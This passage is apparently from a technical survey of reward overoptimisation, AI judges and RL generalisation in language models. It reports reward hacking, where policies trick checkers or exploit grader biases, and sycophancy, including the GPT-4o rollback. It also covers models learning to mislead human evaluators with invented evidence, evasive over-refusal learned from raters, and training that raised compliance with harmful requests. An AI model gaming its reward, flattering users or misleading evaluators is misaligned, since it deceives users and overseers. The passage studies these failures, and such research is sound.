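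In the best-of-1,000 example, $r$ is about 0.71. If training shifts the whole distribution of scores up by one standard deviation, the formula guarantees a true gain of 0.1 standard deviations. The actual gain would be 0.71, because errors in that example are independent of quality. After a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the formula guarantees no gain, and the policy might be worse than before training. The guarantee is weak because it covers every kind of error consistent with the correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

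Laidlaw and colleagues also tested an RLHF setting, with a large reward model standing in for the true objective and a smaller one as the proxy. The true reward fell from 16.37 for the starting policy to 9.16 after training with no penalty, which counts as reward hacking under their definition. A policy whose true reward had peaked and then fallen, but was still above 16.37, would be overoptimised but would not count as reward hacking.

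### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimisation carefully. Using people would have required fresh judgements at every stage of every run, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

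The gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early benefit of optimisation, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that benefit shrinks. Both values depend on the optimisation method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

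The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The researchers chose their formula for best-of-n results using data up to the best of 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

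The two coefficients correspond roughly to two kinds of Goodhart failure. With normal, independent errors, the gain would keep growing roughly in proportion to $d$, and noise would only make the slope shallower. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional failure, and the eventual decline, which $\beta$ describes, mainly to extremal failure.

Larger reward models were more robust. The researchers varied reward model size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion. The coefficients changed smoothly with size, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size. More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially,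 but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring, since a larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner, though the comparison covers only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which is itself an imperfect record of what people want. True quality, as judged by people, could peak earlier than the gold score does.

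The theory of tails does not easily explain the decline. It predicts that light-tailed errors should never cause a decline if they are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues found that open reward models seem to have light-tailed errors. They think the errors are not independent of quality. Suppose a grader is accurate about very good and very bad responses but erratic about mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre responses that happen to be overrated, and harder selection cannot raise quality above mediocre, even though the errors are normally distributed. In real reward models, the features that earn undeserved points may also make a response worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory that does not assume independence.

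### How far the curves hold

A similar decline occurs in some newer methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Overoptimisation therefore seems to come from optimising hard on limited preference data, with or without a separate reward model.

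Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The reason is similar to the one behind the best-of-1,000 calculation. In the paper's model, $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ responses, and the expected quality of the best of $N$ responses grows only as $\sqrt{2 \log N}$. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the policy can learn nothing more from the comparisons.

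They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they searched for the $n$, up to 8,192, that gave the best gold score on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that best score, while $M$ explained only 57.1%. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the result is better evidence for slow growth than for the square root. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

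More data justifies little extra optimisation. Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, and doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, without training a policy or using human preferences, so the exact figures may not carry over to a full RLHF run.

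### The reward model has to generalise too

In the theory behind that formula, the gain levels off when the proxy is optimised too hard, but in Gao's experiments it reversed. The difference comes from how the grader scores unfamiliar responses. The theoretical proxy gives an average score to any response it has no data about, so there is nothing to exploit. A trained reward model extrapolates from the responses it has seen and may give a strange response a very high score.

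Optimisation produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, as happened with OpenAI's summarisers. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except for one odd type, which it scores 1 point too high. If that type makes up 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's responses, a test on 10,000 of them would include about one example. Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.1$, an extra point makes a response about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. The odd type would then make up about 69% of the optimised policy's output.

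A reward model can be extremely accurate on average and still be a poor target for optimisation. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make the same point about simulators for training agents in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. A simulator may be 99% accurate and still fail on one crucial step that an agent learns to visit repeatedly. But average accuracy has some use, since Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons were about equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size.

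Optimising a flawed reward hard complicates the question of whether reinforcement learning generalises. A policy may transfer everything it learned to a new kind of task and still do badly, because the grader's judgement did not transfer to the responses the policy produced during training. Optimisation also moves the policy specifically towards responses that the grader overrates. An ordinary change in conditions, such as a model trained on news articles having to read legal contracts, does not target the model's weaknesses in this way.

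### When optimising a proxy is safe

Optimising a proxy is fairly safe while the policy still produces the kinds of responses developers have checked the grader on. Gao's curves suggest stopping before true quality peaks, but the proxy score keeps rising past that point, so developers need a separate measure, such as fresh human judgements, to find it. The curves' coefficients were fitted to one family of models, and a developer would have to fit them again for a new grader.

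A program that marks each attempt pass or fail avoids enormous errors, because no attempt can earn more than 1. As Kwa and colleagues note, a bounded reward rules out catastrophic failure of the kind they describe. What matters then is how many of the passes are false. Let $h$ be the share of attempts that solve the problem honestly and $f$ the share that pass by a trick:

$$\text{false share of passes} = \frac{f}{f + h}$$

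If a policy solves a problem honestly in 10% of attempts and tricks the checker in 0.1%, about 1% of the passes are false. Every pass earns the same reward, so optimising for passes alone doesn't inherently favour the false ones. But on a problem that the policy solves honestly only once in 100,000 attempts, the same rate of tricking makes 99% of the passes false, and training mostly teaches the trick. A checker that is safe on easy problems can therefore become unsafe when developers move on to harder ones without changing it.

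## Human and AI judges as sources of reward

No program can check whether an apology sounds sincere or whether a summary keeps the points that matter. For such tasks, the reward has to come from a judge, either a person or another language model. Training then pushes the policy towards what that judge tends to prefer.

### How an AI judge's opinion becomes a reward

Anthropic developed reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) partly because its human raters had trained a model to be evasive. The company had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two responses. Refusing to discuss a subject is harmless, so the workers rewarded it, and the model learned to answer sensitive questions with replies like "I can't answer that". *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the workers' judgements about harm with a language model's.

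They first wrote 16 principles. One was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". A model already trained to be helpful then answered prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It used a principle to criticise its own answer, then rewrote it. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers produced a policy that already behaved fairly well, so reinforcement learning had good responses to reinforce.

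In the next stage, this policy wrote two responses to each prompt. The judge, a separate model, received the conversation, one principle picked at random and the two responses marked A and B, followed by the words "The answer is:". The researchers took the judge's probabilities for A and B as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1. If the judge gave A a probability of 0.42 and B 0.18, the label was 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

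A reward model then learned to reproduce these labels. Under the preference formula used in RLHF, the difference in score that exactly fits a label $p$ is

$$r(x, A) - r(x, B) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A label of 70% corresponds to a difference of 0.85 between the two scores, and a label of 99.9% to a difference of 6.9. No finite difference matches a label of 100%, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results from graded labels than from all-or-nothing ones. When they had the judge reason step by step before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60%, which caps the difference at 0.41, worked best.

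The reward model learned from about 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. Training then continued as in RLHF. Crowdworkers found the resulting model more harmless than one trained entirely on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the crowdworkers were now told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the other model had been trained on labels collected under the old instructions. This also shows a practical advantage of AI judges, since developers who change their minds about what they want can rewrite a principle instead of collecting new human labels.

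### The first direct comparison with human feedback

Bai and colleagues did not test AI labels against human ones on equal terms. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did so at Google. Every policy and reward model started from the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the largest version served as the judge. Because the order of two responses can affect which one a language model prefers, the researchers put each pair to the judge twice, in both orders, and averaged the results. Human evaluators then ranked the finished policies' responses:

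| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

No difference between RLAIF and RLHF in the table is statistically significant. In a third task, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

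Both methods made responses longer. After a correction for length, both still beat SFT on summaries and dialogue, but neither meaningfully beat it on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences. All the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so the figures do not show how either policy would perform on a different kind of request.

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model, whose training data become outdated as the policy changes. In direct scoring, the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities:

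$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x, y)$$

A judge that splits its probability equally between 7 and 8 gives a score of 7.5, which the algorithm rescales to a value between −1 and 1. Evaluators preferred the directly scored policy's summaries 60% of the time when both policies were trained with the same small judge.

### Scattered errors and repeated ones

That small judge agreed with people's choices between summaries only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large judge. Yet evaluators preferred the policy trained on the small judge's labels to the SFT policy 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% achieved with the large judge.

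One likely reason is that many of the small judge's mistakes cancelled out. The score that judgement $j$ gives to a response can be split into three parts:

$$s_j(y) = V(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon_j(y)$$

Here $V$ is true quality, $b$ is an error that recurs in every judgement, and $\varepsilon_j$ is an error that varies from one judgement to the next. Averaging $k$ independent judgements divides the variance of the varying error by $k$ but does not change $b$. Fitting a reward model to thousands of comparisons has a similar effect, because the model cannot predict a tired rater's mistake but can easily learn a preference for bullet points that is consistent across the labels.

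Reinforcement learning can turn a judge's mild but consistent preference into a nearly fixed habit in the model. Suppose a single AI judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the longer answer 0.41 higher, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by about 58. If instead half of a group of human raters like long answers and half like short ones, their preferences cancel and length does not affect the reward.

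Human feedback varies between annotators, as Liu and colleagues stress in their statistical survey. An AI judge is usually one model applied to every comparison, so more of its errors recur. AI judges tend to favour long answers, certain styles and text like their own, and Wang and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to exploit these biases. In an extreme case, Karpathy's judge gave full marks to "dhdhdhdh", a mistake that a varied group of people would be unlikely to all make.

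The Anthropic experiment offers some support for the claim that AI judges are easier to exploit than human ones. When Bai and colleagues trained too long against their reward model, the policy began telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most of the provocative prompts. They also found that drawing on 16 principles made the reward model noticeably more robust than using one throughout, as one would expect if varying the principles turned some of the repeated error into scattered error. But neither they nor Lee and colleagues optimised equally hard against human and AI judges to see which failed first, so the claim rests more on argument than on measurement.

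People are also an imperfect standard for comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared rating two responses separately with ranking them against each other. For both human and AI judges, the ratings contradicted the ranking in 60% of comparisons. Changing the form of the question may therefore change what the policy learns, whether people or AI models answer it.

### Flattery and persuasion

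Averaging ratings from many people doesn't remove errors that most of them share. For example, people tend to rate agreeable answers too highly, which can train a model to be sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

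A user rating a reply about their own business plan has more reason to enjoy flattery than a paid annotator comparing two answers to somebody else's question. Who the human judge is can therefore matter as much as the fact that the judge is human.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a subtler failure, in which training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered a two-choice question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. It was trained with one of two reward models, built either from judgements of such arguments or from the general preferences of chatbot users. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run the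 code and write their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Rise in wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The question-answering model learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the story, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests a student would probably try.

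However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code for the story task. The reward models never saw the story, so they could not reward correctness. The program also cut each story off after about 480 tokens, so the policy saw only the opening. GPT-4o judged that at least 86% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

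They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the same new model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the specialised reward model.

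The story experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It does show that a policy learns to sound right when it cannot find the truth and its grader cannot check it. Wen's team replied that human judges in the earlier study behind their data had not had the whole story either. A rater with three minutes to assess a summary of a long report is in a similar position. The programming result has held up better, although the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has rerun it with that corrected. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because the students tended to check programs that way, and did not use human ratings as the reward.

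### New prompts and lost variety

A judge's preferences might also fail to carry over to prompts unlike those in training. Robert Kirk and colleagues tested this on summarisation and instruction-following in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). RLHF generalised better than SFT to unfamiliar inputs, especially those furthest from the training data, but its responses were much less varied. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives the same general picture of good performance on new prompts and a narrow range of responses.

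The first finding has some theoretical support. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a limit on how much worse a trained policy can do on new data than in training. With $n$ training examples, the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many examples halve it. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of a response's features and that the training data cover those features well. Bounds of this type apply to new examples from the same source as the training data. They do not explain why RLHF should do well on a different kind of input, or show whether the reward was right.

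The loss of variety follows from the objective. Suppose a user asks for the opening of a story, and the reference model has five candidates, each with a 20% chance. The reward model scores them 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, differences so small that many readers would not notice them. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives the first opening 64% of the time and the last about 1%. This happens even when the optimisation works correctly, because the reward model scores each response separately, and a policy gets no reward for being able to write five different ones.

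Less varied responses may be an improvement when a question has one right answer, but they are a drawback when someone wants ten ideas. They also limit later training, because a policy cannot be rewarded for a response it has stopped producing. *RLHF Deciphered* adds that a base model's probabilities often match how frequently it is right, and that RLHF can destroy this match. Developers can recover some variety by rewarding it. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports average gains in variety of 18% and 14% over ordinary RLHF for two small Llama models writing summaries.

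### Reinforcement or a stronger teacher

RLAIF may succeed less because of reinforcement learning than because the judge is a stronger model than the one being trained. Many open projects first used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then had GPT-4 judge its responses. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the answers used for fine-tuning instead.

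All the methods used the same prompts. Training on GPT-4's preferences generally raised a model's win rate by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

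The researchers explain this with a simulation of 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses centre on the 80th percentile for quality and the student's on the 40th. A judge can only choose among the responses it receives, and the student produces hardly any good ones, so copying the teacher works better than refining the student.

Two features of the experiment limit the conclusion. GPT-4 also marked the final test, and if its marks favour text in its own style, that would have helped the models trained to copy it. The other models had an advantage too, since they had trained on GPT-4's preferences. More importantly, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of compared responses. The student model never received scores for new responses as it improved. Full reinforcement learning provides those scores, which might help the model find responses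 better than its first ones.

For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues trained a policy with scores given directly by a judge that was exactly the same model as the initial policy. Evaluators preferred the trained policy's responses to the original's 66% of the time, an improvement that a stronger teacher cannot explain. The model could evidently recognise a better response more reliably than it could produce one, and reinforcement learning used that ability to improve its responses. Sharma's finding matters most to developers who can copy a stronger model, which a laboratory training the world's strongest model cannot do.

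Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their result to human feedback, because people compare answers more easily than they write good ones, whereas GPT-4 writes a good answer at least as easily as it compares two.

### Rubrics

The comparisons in these studies ask a judge for one overall verdict. A newer approach, which Lambert's textbook describes as a way to extend reinforcement learning to fields without checkable answers, breaks the verdict into parts. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. An AI judge decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward can be the weighted share that it meets:

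$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. For example, if a user describes chest pain, the rubric might give 5 points for advising an emergency call, 2 for asking about existing conditions and 1 for plain language. A response in plain language that advises the call but doesn't ask about existing conditions scores 6 out of 8, or 0.75.

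"Does it advise an emergency call?" is easier to answer than "Which response is better?", and the judge's taste in style has less effect on the answer. If the score looks wrong, a developer can see which criterion caused it. But a response could advise the call, then spend three paragraphs explaining that the pain is probably indigestion, and still keep its 5 points unless somebody had thought to forbid this. Wang and colleagues argue that every reward reduces a complicated aim to a simple score, so good and bad responses can get the same score. They list rubric grading among the methods that a policy can exploit by hiding its errors. A rubric makes it easier to inspect how the aim was simplified, but its author has to know in advance what a good response contains.

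### Where experts disagree

Nobody can write a complete rubric for what makes a research idea promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can still judge such ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The human judges agreed with one another on which proposal was better only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68% among confident judgements made after discussion. The final test contains 92 pairs whose scores differ by at least two points, and Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77%.

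The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models at working as agents. Almost every model in the test was within two standard deviations of chance. The test had so few pairs that each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the rankings are unreliable. Still, progress on other tasks has evidently not brought a clear improvement on this one.

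A judge that is right 60% of the time can still be useful as a source of reward. Lee's small judge was barely better than that and still improved a policy, so much depends on whether the judge's errors repeat. Some errors on TASTE do seem to repeat. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those belong to the 92 pairs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

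Reinforcement learning relies on that kind of comparison, because it usually ranks a policy's attempts at the same prompt against each other. A policy trained on such a judge's verdicts would probably learn to write proposals that stick closely to the question, whether or not the experiments were worth doing. Replacing the judge with researchers working alone would not help much, given their 53% agreement. The better human labels required four researchers per question, a round of discussion and the removal of close cases. Even those labels only record which proposals experts found promising, since nobody ran the experiments.

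## Whether skills learned by reinforcement carry over to new tasks

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answers, so experiments on transfer need not depend on a judge's taste. In most of these experiments, researchers train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with RLVR and the other with SFT, usually on solutions that a stronger model wrote. They then test both copies on tasks that were not in the training.

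### New rules for an old game

The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became the slogan of this debate. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a small Meta model that accepts images, on two tasks and then changed the tasks' rules.

One task was a card game in which the model received four playing cards and had to make 24 by arithmetic, using each card's number once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. For example, with a king, a 2, a 5 and a 7, the old rule allows 10 + 2 + 5 + 7. Under the new rule that sum is 27, so the model needs a different solution, such as 13 × 2 − (7 − 5).

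In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test it had to use relative ones such as "slightly right". Both tasks came in a text version and an image version. After a first stage of SFT, one copy continued with reinforcement learning and another with more SFT, using the same computing power. The table gives success rates under the new rules for the card game, and the share of correct steps for navigation:

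| Task under new rules | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Most of the difference arises because scores fell sharply for the copies trained by supervised fine-tuning, which kept applying the old rule regardless of the prompt. Reinforcement learning raised scores by only 3 to 11 percentage points, though the gains were larger when only the appearance of the task changed. Training on routes in New York raised the model's score on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, and training on black cards raised its success rate with red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%.

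After a wrong answer, the checking program also reported the error to the model and let it try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed ten attempts per hand, reinforcement learning improved the model's performance on the card game under new rules by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points when they allowed only one. Much of what carried over may therefore have been skill at using feedback.

The success of reinforcement learning also depended on how much supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model had received first. Without any SFT, the model's output was so long and unfocused that the program could not find an answer to reward, and every run failed. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the old rule, and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

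### From mathematics to other subjects

A card game with altered rules is still the same card game. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tried a longer jump. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics alone. The SFT copy learned from correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, while the RL copy received only a reward for correct final answers. These are some of the results, in per cent:

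| Test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies learned mathematics and improved at science and planning. They differed on programming and on tasks that need little reasoning, where the SFT copy lost abilities that the RL copy kept. Huan and colleagues also found that, across more than 20 published models, training method predicted transfer better than size or architecture did. Those models differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

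Some of these scores probably measure something other than knowledge. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% has most likely stopped giving answers in a form that the marking program can read. This is still a fault, since a user who asks for "yes" or "no" wants one of those words, but it is different from forgetting what is true.

The study's summary measure also exaggerates transfer. It divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics, and low starting scores inflate relative gains. The RL copy's score on the planning test rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%. That is about 87% of its total relative gain on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics. Its relative gains on the other three were between 7% and 37%.

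### Giving supervised fine-tuning a fair chance

The evidence against SFT is weaker when models are trained for longer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) first repeated Huan's result by training Qwen3-14B-Base once on about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions. Then they trained the model on the same solutions eight times. Its programming score fell from 37.5% to 14.8% after 20 updates, then rose to 55.1% after 640. Its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 36.1%, then rose to 68.9% by the end of training.

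During the dip, the model wrote extremely long responses that looked like careful reasoning but kept pursuing unproductive approaches. With more training, its responses became shorter and more accurate. A researcher who stopped training during the dip would have concluded that SFT destroys general ability.

The choice of training solutions mattered as much as the amount of training. When the model was trained on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, its programming score dropped to 20.4% and did not recover. Training on long solutions to Countdown, another arithmetic game, raised its score on AIME 2024 from 14.7% to 41.7% and its programming score to 43.8%. Countdown teaches almost no mathematics, but the solutions contain a lot of trying, checking and backtracking, and the model seems to have learned those habits. A much smaller model from the same family,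 with 1.7 billion parameters, learned only to imitate the surface of careful reasoning. On one problem it wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

Habits can also carry over to tasks where they are unwanted. After training on the long mathematics solutions, the 14-billion-parameter model complied with 53.7% of harmful requests, up from 20.0%. Training on the same solutions without the exploratory reasoning raised the figure only to 23.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways past obstacles, and that it now treated its own tendency to refuse as an obstacle.

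They also compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems and for the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, with 66.0% against 19.7% on AIME 2024. But the SFT model learned from a stronger model's full solutions, and the two methods used different amounts of computing power. Huan's team had reached 55.7% on AIME 2024 by reinforcement learning from the same base model. When two competent teams get such different results from reinforcement learning, a single comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

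### Matching the number of attempts

In Huan's comparison, as in most others, the SFT copy saw one solution per problem while the RL copy learned from many attempts at each. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, removed this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged its scores on twelve tests outside mathematics, including science, planning, Chinese examinations and everyday physics:

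| Training | Average outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.8 |
| RL, eight rollouts per problem | 43.8 |
| SFT, one solution per problem, by the stronger Qwen3-14B | 34.9 |
| SFT, one solution per problem, by the RL-trained model | 38.7 |
| SFT, about eight per problem, by Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |
| SFT, about eight per problem, by the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT, about eight per problem, 90% by the RL-trained model and 10% by Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |

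SFT generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both used the same number of attempts. SFT's small lead in the last row is within the noise, because each score has a standard error of about 0.4 and the researchers ran each kind of training only once. About 98,600 of the 138,000 attempts in the larger SFT datasets had wrong final answers, yet including them helped, perhaps because many wrong solutions contain good steps.

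Hou's team thinks that more attempts help because they include rarer methods. An AI model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, such as parity arguments and generating functions, and most methods appeared in few solutions. When the researchers removed the solutions that used rare methods, the trained model succeeded with such methods 40 times on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 108 times when those solutions were kept. Repeating a smaller set of solutions did not make up for the missing variety. Ren's team, by contrast, found that a model learned more from eight passes through 2,500 solutions than from one pass through 20,000. Their solutions were much harder for the model to imitate, so it may have needed the repetition.

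The slogan is therefore not true in general, but reinforcement learning keeps part of its advantage. SFT matched it only when copying a model that reinforcement learning had already trained. When SFT used the same number of attempts from a stronger model, it finished 7 points behind. Imitation can pass on the gains once they exist, and reinforcement learning produced them using only a list of correct answers.

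It is unclear how much of the 10-point gain counts as transfer. About four fifths of it comes from three of the twelve tests, and on five others reinforcement learning moved the score by a point or less. On MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, about chance, and the RL-trained model scored 45.7%. The copy trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, well below chance. Training on mathematics does not erase nearly all the knowledge of a model this size, so it more likely changed whether the model worked through the question and then stated its choice in the expected form. Working through a question before answering is a useful general habit, but learning it is a much smaller achievement than getting better at science by practising algebra.

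### Why the RL-trained model forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) attribute the difference in forgetting to how far each method moves the model from its starting point. A new task usually has many solutions, and they argue that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 3%, and gets it wrong in the rest. Reinforcement learning raises both methods in proportion to how often the model already uses them. If it removes all the errors, the policy uses A about 91% of the time and B about 9%. The KL divergence from the original model is then

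$$\ln \frac{1}{0.30 + 0.03} \approx 1.1$$

which is the smallest value possible for a policy that is always right. Now suppose a teacher always uses B. A student that copies the teacher perfectly is also always right, but its divergence is $\ln(1/0.03) \approx 3.5$. To make B its only method, it has to abandon the method it knew best, and the same parameters support its other skills.

Pari and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot, whichever method had trained it. In one experiment, a small network had to label each even handwritten digit with any even number and each odd digit with any odd number, so many labellings were correct. When they used supervised fine-tuning to train the network on the correct labelling closest to its original behaviour, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement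 learning. The protection against forgetting therefore comes from staying close to the original behaviour, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that.

Hou's results fit this account. Solutions by the RL-trained model, which was closely related to the base model, made better teaching material than solutions by a stronger but less closely related model. The reinforcement learning run also used no KL penalty, so such a penalty cannot explain why the model kept its general abilities. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher corrects responses that the student produced, is based on the same reasoning.

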